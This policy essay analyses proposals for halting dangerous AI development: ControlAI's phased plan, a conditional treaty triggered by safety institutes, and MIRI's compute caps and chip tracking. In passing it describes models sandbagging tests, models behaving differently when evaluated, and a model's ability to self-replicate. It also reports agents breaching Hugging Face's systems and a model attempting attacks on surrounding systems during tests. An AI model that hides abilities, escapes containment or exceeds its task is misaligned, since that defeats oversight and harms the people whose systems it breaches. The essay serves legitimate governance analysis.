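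The same reader then guessed that company-run switches were a temporary measure until the plan's hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip features that would let someone check or restrict how the owner uses the chips, became common. The brief partly addresses the complaint by letting the AI Safety Board order a shutdown, but this still depends on the company obeying, and in an emergency the delay could matter. Chips with built-in controls could remove the delay. However, they would do nothing about the millions of chips already sold, and anyone who hacked the controls could switch off other people's data centres.

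### How Phase 0 could fail

In June 2025, ControlAI and the research organisation Apart Research held a short competition to find weaknesses in the plan. One entry, Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), recommended changes but concluded that even with them the plan would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A reviewer praised it for raising the problem of sandbagging, where a model appears less capable in tests than it is. This would undermine all the rules that depend on what a model can do. A developer might train a model to hide an ability, or the model might hide it without being told to.

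The reviewer also noted that Phase 0 gives countries little incentive to join its treaty system. Another entrant developed this point by examining how the plan would work in China, and found four ways it could fail there, some of which would also apply in other countries.

The first problem is political control of the regulator. Phase 0 relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" and the power to halt training runs, permanently withdraw licences, prosecute individuals and even dissolve a company and auction its assets. The critic doubted that any Chinese agency could use such powers against a company the leadership favoured. As an example of political influence over regulators, the critic cited the financial group Ant, whose stock market flotation Chinese regulators blocked at the last minute in 2020 after its founder criticised the country's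 financial rules. An AI regulator under similar influence might overlook an under-reported training run, then a doctored test, and eventually protect a project it was supposed to stop.

The critic would require demonstrable competence and outside verification instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where Chinese agencies under Party-led ministries work alongside IAEA inspectors. That is a more realistic goal, but the precedent is weaker than it looks because China, as a nuclear-weapon state, chooses which sites to offer for inspection. An AI inspectorate on the same terms would see only the data centres that Beijing chose to offer.

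Local officials might also protect a company from the central government. Between 2013 and 2017, some officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air quality monitors to shield local factories. This changed when the central government sent its own inspection teams. AI companies bring investment and prestige, so a province could similarly help one delay inspections or make its safety assessments look better. The plan's tracking of chips and customers would not help much if the people who fill in the forms have a reason to falsify them. The pollution case suggests using inspectors who don't depend on the local government. The critic proposed that an international body could present some of its monitoring as training and technical support, to spare local officials embarrassment.

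A company could also hide its work from everyone. In the critic's scenario, a laboratory trains several models below the licensing threshold, partly on smuggled chips, and gets its internal review boards to approve them. It then merges them into a far more capable model. This would be hard, because merging separately trained models does not usually give the same result as one large training run, but the brief's rules do leave a gap. The application licence covers changes only to licensed models, so it would not apply to a combination of models that never needed a licence. Regulators could close the gap by counting all the computation that went into the final system.

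Some companies may not need to hide. The critic noted that Chinese models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were catching up with much larger Western ones despite using far less training compute. Reasoning models also improve their answers by using more compute for inference, which training thresholds don't count. The plan guards against this with a compute licence that covers data centres whatever their use, and with four bans that apply to models of any size. However, the regulator would mainly learn from the licence who owns and rents the chips, and the bans work only if someone tests the small models. Regulators would have little reason to test thousands of models that appear harmless.

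The last possibility is that a government joins and later changes its mind. China still depends partly on foreign technology for its most advanced chips, so it has something to lose if others cut it off, but it would have less to lose once it could make its own. The critic cited states that left arms agreements when their interests changed, such as the United States, which withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build missile defences. The comparison is fair because the plan has to last 20 years, which may be long enough for China to become self-sufficient in chips. The United States already faces a similar temptation, since it has less to gain from an agreement that lets its rival catch up. Even an independent domestic regulator cannot solve this problem, and ControlAI leaves it to Phase 1.

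### Phase 1 and the order of events

The institutions of Phase 1 are meant to make the controls last by keeping governments that distrust each other inside the system and stopping anyone who tries to build superintelligence outside it. One of them is GUARD, a joint international project on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. A forum reader described the core idea as a Manhattan Project for intelligence combined with a ban on competitors, which would make it similar to MAGIC. Like the rest of the plan, Phase 1 is a proposal to policymakers, and diplomats would still have to turn it into treaty articles.

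The reader suggested that GUARD should sell shares and subscriptions to win over the industry and shorten the dangerous period before safe AI arrives. This would raise money and perhaps help with recruiting. But investors would want GUARD to release stronger products every year, and removing that pressure is a large part of the plan's purpose. A monopoly with shareholders could be worse than a competitive market in this respect, because no rival would point out its mistakes.

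The critic's main complaint about Phase 1 was that it addresses the risk of defection too late, once the system is already running, when countries need a reason to join at the start. The critic suggested sanctions against countries that stay out and rewards for members, such as a senior role in GUARD, access to advanced chips with built-in controls, exclusive use of the best safety-tested models, and a share of the profits from any safe AGI. Chips are probably the most persuasive reward, and also the riskiest, because a state that later left would have the equipment for a breakout if the built-in controls failed.

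ControlAI's plan puts domestic rules before a treaty, so governments can start without waiting for each other. Its later campaign, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, follows the same order. Domestic rules would also make a treaty easier to verify, because a government must count its own chips before it can show others how many it has. The disadvantage is that the first country to act bears most of the risk. If the United States leads by around six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, it would have very little time to get from Phase 0 to Phase 1. A law that takes effect only when other major powers pass a similar one would avoid this problem, but it would give each of them an excuse to wait.

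### Phase 2 and the missing science

Phase 2 would build a "science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the science of measurement) and develop methods for designing AI that is safe from the start. Miotti seems to consider this particularly important. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, the segment on a science of intelligence lasts about 20 minutes, roughly twice as long as the one on monitoring training runs.

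But regulators would need this science in Phase 0. They cannot reliably enforce a ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence without a way to measure intelligence, and they cannot judge a safety case without knowing what makes a system safe. Until better tests exist, they would have to rely on compute thresholds and their own judgement, and they would face the most pressure to approve new models when they were least able to tell which ones were dangerous. The sensible response would be to refuse approval in doubtful cases, which would make Phase 0 a near-total ban on new frontier models, even if the licensing rules appear to allow them.

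Research on measurement could start during Phase 0, and some already has. But the science may take longer than 20 years, or it may be impossible to make AI far beyond human ability safe. One forum reader proposed a further phase for that case, in which people would work on increasing human intelligence.

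## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: a halt triggered by safety institutes

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let developers keep developing more capable AI until government testers find that a model has become too dangerous. ControlAI's plan would instead halt that development first and look for ways to make more capable AI safe during the halt. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed the treaty in TIME in November 2024. In March 2025, he published a fuller design with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin in their review of earlier proposals.

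Barten wanted a halt that governments might accept. The campaign group PauseAI had already proposed a treaty to pause development worldwide, but he thought many people would reject that while AI was doing a lot of good and AGI might still be far off. He also thought another breakthrough like the transformer might put AGI within reach of a few months' training, which would leave no time to negotiate. So he wanted states to agree on the terms early and stop development only when the danger was close. At least the United States and China would have to sign, because one country's friendly AI would not necessarily stop another country's unfriendly one.

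When the article appeared on an online forum as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a reader asked whether the proposal meant racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. It would if the halt were triggered too late or the tests missed the danger. Barten's article leaves both the timing of the trigger and the reliability of the tests to the testers.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular precaution if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents the idea as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing AI development unnecessarily. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help amateurs make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has safeguards that reliably block such help.

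Barten took the idea from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the most prominent AI researchers, and three of their co-authors are from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The paper presents if-then commitments as a stopgap. Companies would make them, outsiders would scrutinise them, and regulators would use the best ones to write standards for everyone.

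Bengio and colleagues proposed that governments adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows. This could appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance, since anyone who expects slow progress also expects the strict rules to be little burden. They also wanted governments to be ready to halt development in response to worrying abilities, until adequate protections exist. Barten proposed a treaty that would make this halt an obligation between states. A government that wanted to avoid the halt would then have to break the treaty or withdraw from it, whereas a company can rewrite its own promise when a competitor pulls ahead.

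In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that current tests can't reliably show that a model is safe, so decisions that depend on a model staying below a red line need large safety margins. Barten's phrase for the trigger, "too close to loss of control", allows for a margin but doesn't set its size.

### Who falls under the treaty, and the three audits

The treaty would apply to developers who train models above a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues leave the figure, the method of counting compute and any later changes to the national AI safety institutes, which ControlAI's proposal would turn into regulators. The institutes could also add other measures to the threshold. Being able to adjust the threshold would help the institutes keep up with algorithmic progress, but a government would have to sign without knowing which of its companies the treaty covered.

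Ideally, the rules would cover both companies and governments, in civilian and military work. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory such as MAGIC either, so it would face the same audits as other developers.

Above the threshold, developers would have to pass three kinds of audit. In model audits, testers measure what a model can do and try to make it misbehave (red-teaming). The institutes or other public bodies would do at least some of this work during training, at intervals the institutes approve. They would need more than an ordinary user's "black-box" access. With full "white-box" access, testers can examine a model's weights and internal activity and train it further. Further training can undo a model's refusals and show whether it still has the dangerous abilities its developer trained it not to use.

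Information security audits would check whether thieves could steal the model. Governance audits would check how the developer manages risk and whether it has a "safety culture", a nuclear industry term for putting safety first in practice. The IAEA assesses safety culture at nuclear facilities by visiting, reading documents and interviewing staff. Accredited private firms could do both audits for AI, since the audits require less secret information than testing the model itself. Scholefield and colleagues don't specify what happens if a company with very poor security has a model that seems harmless. Their treaty's pause depends on the risk from the model, so the institutes would have to count the chance of theft as part of that risk.

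### What counts as unacceptable risk

In the TIME article, Barten suggested a limit for the risk of loss of control. A laboratory could continue with a general model if it showed that this risk was below, "say, 0.002% per year", which he described as the level people accept for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper cites an American goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year, or 0.01%. That is five times Barten's figure, and core damage does not necessarily harm anyone outside the plant.

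The comparison with reactors is too lenient toward AI. Barten fears human extinction, and a 0.002% annual chance of killing eight billion people means 160,000 expected deaths a year. His limit also seems to apply to each model separately, so fifty models at the limit would carry a combined risk of about 0.1% a year, or 2% over twenty years. A stricter number would not help much, because nobody knows how to calculate the risk of losing control of an AI to three decimal places. Reactor engineers can estimate risk from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but no comparable record exists for loss of control.

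Scholefield and colleagues dropped the figure and widened the definition. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use. They may ask the developer for a safety case showing that risks stay below quantified levels, but the paper doesn't set those levels. A model that could not escape human control but could help terrorists would pass under the 2024 version and might fail under this one. The wider rule covers more dangers but gives the institutes a much harder judgement to make.

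Both versions leave out some dangers. In its summary of the paper, the Existential Risk Observatory lists several not yet addressed, including mass unemployment, the gradual loss of human influence, and the political dangers of a superintelligence that does exactly what its owner wants. The institutes could not pause a model because of any of these.

### A model that fails its audit

Suppose the institutes set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, as in the EU's AI Act, and an American company starts a run of 10^26. With 20,000 H100s doing useful work half the time, the run would take almost four months and cross the threshold after about twelve days. The company rents its chips from a cloud provider, which the treaty would require to report its customers' computing use, so the authorities would learn of the run much as they would under ControlAI's licences.

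Private auditors approve the company's security and procedures. Halfway through training, staff at the American institute test the model. They train it a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and find that it can copy itself to another server and keep running there without help. Bengio and colleagues list this ability, autonomous self-replication, among those auditors should look for. The company objects that customers will never have the altered version. The institute asks for a safety case and finds the risk unacceptable because the case depends on the refusals its staff easily removed.

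It is less clear who would then order the pause. Scholefield and colleagues write in their abstract that the network of institutes would have "authority to pause development", but their recommendations make each state responsible for enforcing a pause. The US government would probably need a domestic law requiring it to act on the institute's finding. Without such a law, a president who favored the company could do nothing, and other countries would have to treat this as a breach of the treaty, for which the paper includes no penalties.

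If the government acts and the company stops training, the company still has a partly trained model that can copy itself. The recommendations don't specify whether the company may run the model, may study it to find the fault, or must delete it, nor what evidence would end the pause. The company would need to study the model to fix it, but might use that permission to continue development. The TIME version would have halted "any potentially unsafe training" in the signatory countries, while the 2025 version pauses only the model that failed, so a Chinese company with a similar model could continue until its own audit found the same ability.

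China would also want proof that the Americans had stopped. Scholefield and colleagues rank the ways to check, from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, remote sensing such as satellite images, inspections, and monitoring features built into chips. The easiest methods can show where the chips are and perhaps how much power they use, but not which model they are training. This matters especially for a treaty that pauses single models, because the data centre can lawfully stay busy with other work, so someone would have to inspect it from the inside. The paper allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. It also suggests that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but doesn't create one.

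The hardest case is one where the institutes disagree. If the American institute approved the model and the Chinese one wanted it stopped, the paper has no rule for deciding between them. Each obvious rule has a serious drawback:

- If the developer's home institute decides, companies will want to work wherever the institute is most lenient.
- If any institute can stop a model, a government can use its institute to hold back a rival's best company.
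- If a majority decides, the United States or China could lose a vote about its own industry, and neither is likely to sign on those terms.

The first rule would probably apply by default. Scholefield and colleagues cite Marta Ziosi and others, who argue that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction, and so would have to recognise each other's results. Britain and the United States had already tested models together, including OpenAI's o1, but they are allies. China had no official institute when the paper came out. Researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work, and at least one, the Shanghai AI Lab, builds large models itself. Under the treaty, one of them would need the authority to stop Chinese companies, and Americans would need to trust it.

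### What the earlier proposals agree on

Scholefield and colleagues don't say how many proposals they review, but a footnote lists eleven works published since 2023. Miotti is an author of three, so the list represents fewer than eleven independent opinions. Besides the treaties by Miotti and Wasil and by Bilge, the most specific are PauseAI's proposal, a certification scheme by Robert Trager and others, and a framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others.

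| Proposal | Where oversight starts | What happens above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 FLOP | Safeguards, then only an international laboratory above 10^24 |
| Bilge | 10^23 FLOP | Only a joint laboratory, up to 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Trager and others | 10^24 FLOP | Developers need a licence |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP, or other measures such as expected abilities | Tests decide whether development continues |
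| Cass-Beggs and others | No figure, a "tolerable" level of risk | Only a joint laboratory, and nobody once the risk is "unacceptable" |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A figure the institutes would choose | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable |

Most of the proposals rely on a compute threshold meant to be revised, and many also call for strict information security. But the initial thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, which suggests that nobody knows where the danger begins. Letting the safety institutes set the threshold postpones the argument over where it should be.

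Opinions also differ on who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that their models are safe. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause. A model that answers biology questions well may still be useless to an amateur who wants to make a weapon, so he suggests a randomised trial in which some non-experts get the AI's help and others don't. This would be far more persuasive than a score on biology questions, but it would take time, and the company could keep training until the results came in. The conditional treaty is closer to Miotti and Wasil's position, since the institutes have to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, although the treaty lets them require a safety case without obliging them to.

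Others doubt that a treaty is the right instrument. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer a framework convention and warn that separate treaties on separate AI problems could fragment the law. Another group would strengthen the existing mix of summits, standards bodies and voluntary codes, because it thinks the rivalry between the United States and China will make a treaty too slow to negotiate and ratify. Scholefield and colleagues chose a binding treaty because the risk is severe, but that doesn't show that states will agree to one.

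The proposals also differ on how to attract members. Some offer a share in a joint research project, as MAGIC does, or access to technology. Trager and others propose that an international organisation certify states that meet its standards, and that certified states be required to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Scholefield and colleagues consider shared benefits and trade the most promising incentives. They cite research showing that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had means of enforcement. Their own treaty text includes neither shared benefits nor trade incentives, so it offers states little beyond reduced risk.

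### The institutes in 2026

Barten trusted the institutes partly because they are public and therefore independent of the AI companies. The American institute has since moved closer to the industry and the White House. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of AI models, "we're not going to regulate it". The centre's new duties would push it to resist if a foreign institute tried to pause an American model.

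A March 2026 presentation by the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), listed its priorities as spreading the use of AI in the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, helping with secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list doesn't mention loss of control. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a presidential order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the new name doesn't mean that the centre now works on superintelligence in the usual sense.

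The centre does have access to frontier models, which the treaty needs. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or removed safeguards. This access is close to what the treaty's model audits require, but companies take part by agreement, and the results feed into "voluntary product improvements".

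It also lacks stability. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press report in La Nación, describes an agency with no permanent head that has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job in April, days after starting, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could alter the centre's findings, while others think the connection could bring it more attention and money. This influence is a problem for the treaty because other countries have little reason to accept the centre's word that a model is safe if the White House can soften its findings.

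Some of the most important judgements are now made outside the safety institutes. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that creates a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to selected partners. The test resembles the "if" half of an if-then commitment, but meeting the standard leads to early government access instead of a pause. The process is also voluntary, and foreign institutes can hardly recognise the results of a secret test. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had also not published the voluntary testing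 framework it finalised in August.

The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. By early 2025, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, it too relied on developers to submit their models voluntarily. A treaty would have to turn these institutes from advisers that companies can ignore into regulators.

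### A critical threshold without a treaty

In September 2026, a model crossed one of the red lines described in if-then commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is one such commitment. If a model in development reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, the company must sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

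OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the company's model Astra met the definition of the Critical level. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. By then OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test. OpenAI held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before the announcement. It planned to release Astra soon, with tighter limits on the most advanced hacking abilities.

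This is partly a success for if-then commitments, because OpenAI had written down a threshold, admitted to reaching it and delayed valuable work. But OpenAI chose the threshold itself, ran or commissioned the tests and judged its own safeguards sufficient. No international agreement obliged any government to respond, and OpenAI describes only its own steps.

It is hard to say whether the conditional treaty would have paused Astra. OpenAI's figures on loss of control look reassuring. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. An institute would want to repeat this test, since Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced models may behave differently when they are being evaluated. In misuse tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%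 of requests, up from 59% for the earlier model, leaving OpenAI's other filters to catch the rest. Astra might well have passed under the TIME version of the treaty, which concerned only loss of control. Under the 2025 version, the institutes would have had to decide whether those filters were good enough, which would have required more evidence than a company's blog post.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident did their damage during a test, before any release, which supports the decision to audit models while they are still in training. But the incident also complicates the audits, because testers who remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do may cause the accident they are trying to prevent. An institute with the American centre's budget would need to contain such models at least as well as OpenAI, which had just failed to do so.

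## MIRI's draft agreement: limits on training, chips and research

The conditional treaty depends on testers noticing a dangerous model in time. Scher and colleagues would instead ban training any model above a fixed size, in the hope that nothing smaller is dangerous. A 16-page version of their November 2025 draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

The draft agreement caps training at 10^24 FLOP, the figure Miotti chose in 2023. Most of its other rules exist because the cap would fail alone. Governments could not enforce it without knowing where AI chips are and what they are running, and if algorithms kept improving, developers could train more capable models each year without exceeding it.

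### Superintelligence and the presumption of intent

Article I commits each party not to develop or deploy ASI, and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Because nobody knows how close a given step is to ASI, the article also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward it. Scher and colleagues want this wording to cover accidents as well as deliberate projects. Parties must also help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the agreement from developing or deploying ASI.

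Like the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, Article II defines ASI by its ability to destroy humanity and presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation from the agreement's technical body is trying to build it. The other parties therefore do not have to prove the developer's intent.

The presumption makes no exception for mistakes, and the draft gives the accused no way to rebut it. A weather agency that miscounted and trained a forecasting model with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as trying to build superintelligence. The draft lets other states act against such projects, with force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI, adapted from an American whistleblower bill, may be too broad and that it should not cover harmless programs like spellcheckers. Letting developers rebut the presumption by opening their code and data to inspectors would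 also help.

### Three training limits

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and anyone can do smaller runs without telling the authorities. The ban on post-training starts at 10^23 FLOP and mostly restricts upgrades to models that predate the agreement.

Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so governments could not realistically stop people from using them. Governments could still prevent major upgrades, which take a lot of chips. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that the cap is slightly below the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP).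 A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would affect many companies besides the industry leaders.

The exemption for existing models becomes riskier the longer states take to sign. OpenAI's Astra, for example, would be exempt if the agreement took effect today. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much just by running. If models gain that ability before the agreement takes effect, limits on training will not be enough, and the draft has no comparable limits on inference.

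The limits also apply to each run separately, and the draft has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. A developer could do a hundred post-training runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP without reporting any of them. Together they would use 9 × 10^23 FLOP on an old model, nine times the ban's limit for a single run. Inspectors at a monitored data centre would probably notice, and on a small unmonitored cluster the hundred runs would take almost two years. MIRI acknowledges that counting FLOP is still technically ambiguous in places, and negotiators could resolve this ambiguity by adding a sentence to the draft.

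### Why the cap is 10^24

MIRI does not claim to know how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research on its own. Scaling laws are little help because they predict how well a model will predict unseen text, which is hard to translate into practical abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, when the right response is to brake. It therefore chose a cap below the leading models of 2025, which it considered not yet dangerous, and allowed for better methods in the one or two years before the agreement might take effect. MIRI calls this a "gamble" that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

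The argument is stronger for a cap somewhere below the frontier than for 10^24 in particular. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use, a 10^24 run after two years would be equivalent to one of about 9 × 10^24 at the start. By 2025, about 30 models had used more than 10^25, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. The cap therefore leaves some margin, but faster algorithmic progress would eliminate it.

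MIRI only wants to prevent ASI and other unacceptably dangerous AI, and it hopes that the danger begins well above today's frontier. But because it doesn't know how far above, it recommends much the same cap that someone who mainly feared unemployment might want, one so low that no new model would outperform the existing ones.

### What a monitored run involves

Before starting a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit all its training code and data and an estimate of the computation. The technical body's staff can read the data under supervision but not take copies away. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. During training, staff can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if they find worrying abilities.

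The code may use only methods on a list of approved techniques, the AI Technique Whitelist, which MIRI expects to consist of methods that existed before the agreement. The whitelist would also help enforce the research ban, because if inspectors found a newer method, they would know that someone had been doing forbidden research. But inspectors see only what the developer submits. A company could use a secret method to write better training data, then submit the data without explaining how it was made.

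The middle tier would affect some fairly small projects. If a run at the cap costs a million dollars, one at 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000. A French hospital that wanted to train a model on its scans with 3 × 10^22 FLOP might spend $30,000 on computing. It would have to show its patients' scans to international staff and receive inspectors from two foreign governments.

Article IV deals with this by letting the technical body create carve-outs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities it considers safe. Projects in these categories could expect approval below the cap, or exceed it under supervision. The hospital would probably benefit. But a carve-out requires someone to judge what a model is for, which is the kind of judgement a compute limit is supposed to avoid. That judgement is easy for an image classifier for lung scans, but a large language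 model trained on medical papers could discuss much else, and its developer would have a strong incentive to call it medical technology.

### Sixteen H100s

Article V applies to any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which the draft calls a covered chip cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together on the same task, so three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building qualify. Each cluster must be in a facility that the government has declared to the technical body and that inspectors can reach, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport.

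Governments have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find all these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. They must update the register every 90 days. Moving chips requires the technical body's approval and 14 days' notice. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. Owners may not split up a cluster to escape the rules.

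Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. A large data centre could stay where it is once it had monitoring equipment. A company with a hundred chips would probably have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues want the chips in fewer places because that would make them easier to monitor, and to disable if a government attempts a breakout.

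The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. If the chips do useful work half the time, 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10^24 in about two years.

The chips run half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so both times double, to about 14.6 days and four years. Switching to 8-bit would not lower a run's counted total, because the draft counts each 8-bit operation in full. Developers now sometimes train in 8-bit, so two years is the safer figure for planning.

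The owner of 16 unregistered H100s could therefore reach the monitored range within a week or two with no inspector present. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think small runs pose little risk and a forbidden run would be "somewhat impractical" on such a cluster. MIRI adds that a two-year run would be unprecedented and that somebody might detect it.

A group could go faster by combining clusters. Ten sets of 16 H100s in separate buildings would take 73 days if they lost no time communicating. The draft would treat them as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that they were working together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that recent algorithms could make training on scattered hardware feasible even at the frontier, and recommends countermeasures. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026)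 examines the same threat to the 16-chip rule.

### Finding the chips

*Is a pause enforceable* asks whether every such policy has a breakdown point, a size below which governments can no longer enforce it. As a rough answer, Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

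An H100 uses about 700 watts, similar to an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see the transmission lines. Inspectors could also visit other heavy users of power, such as aluminium smelters, in case someone had turned one into a data centre. But 16 chips use only about 11 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. Governments would have to find clusters this small by searching sales records, interviewing the technicians who install servers, paying owners to hand over chips and posing as buyers to catch smugglers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16 even at the lower figure.

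An appendix to the draft sets out how quickly governments might find clusters of each size. The times below assume chips do useful work half the time.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP in 8-bit | Time in 16-bit | When governments should have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 2.3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 23.4 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 234 days | Day 100 |
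| 16 | 2 years | 4 years | Year 2 |

For these sizes, governments would find each cluster just before it could finish a banned run in 8-bit precision. Clusters of sizes in between could finish before they were found. A cluster of 5,000 chips could finish in 2.3 days, but governments would have until Day 10 to find it. A cluster of 90 chips would need about 130 days, but the search for clusters that small would continue into the second year.

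The schedule also conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100s. A government that kept to the schedule could be in breach of the agreement for well over a year. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. It would be more realistic to start with a limit of perhaps 100 chips and lower it as inspectors improved. Scher and colleagues consider phasing in the duty, largest clusters first, but worry that this would give states more chances to hide chips.

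Under the draft's assumptions, failing to detect a few small clusters would not be a disaster, because a training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP with old methods would produce a model weaker than many already available. A hidden cluster using better methods would be dangerous, and the draft relies on its research ban to prevent that.

Scher and colleagues argue, against some critics, that old chips are worth finding even though factories will soon have made far more new ones. The danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total, since 10,000 hidden chips can train the same model however many others exist. Scher and colleagues also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back.

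### Control of chip production

Article VI would have inspectors follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared facility. This is practical because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and two or three companies make most of the special memory the chips need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain, but still think monitoring is quite feasible. Any factory that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

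Parties could normally sell AI chips to each other with the technical body's approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need approval from every member of the governing council, initially the United States and China. The rules for equipment are stricter because chips last only a few years, while a factory could supply a country with chips long after it withdrew from the agreement.

Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy either. They would also need authorisation to buy ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced processes, including the processors in modern phones. They could still rent monitored AI chips through the cloud. Scher and colleagues see access to chips as an incentive to join. A country with no AI industry might sign to protect its phone supply, without much enthusiasm for the rules.

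The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country builds up a stockpile for a breakout. Critics who want more caution think this is too little. If governments destroyed the existing chips and closed the factories, a state that wanted superintelligence might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much more time to intervene. Scher and colleagues would rather keep the chips because people benefit from using existing AI. They also believe that good monitoring and determined enforcement can prevent a breakout, though this depends on whether inspectors can tell what the chips are doing.

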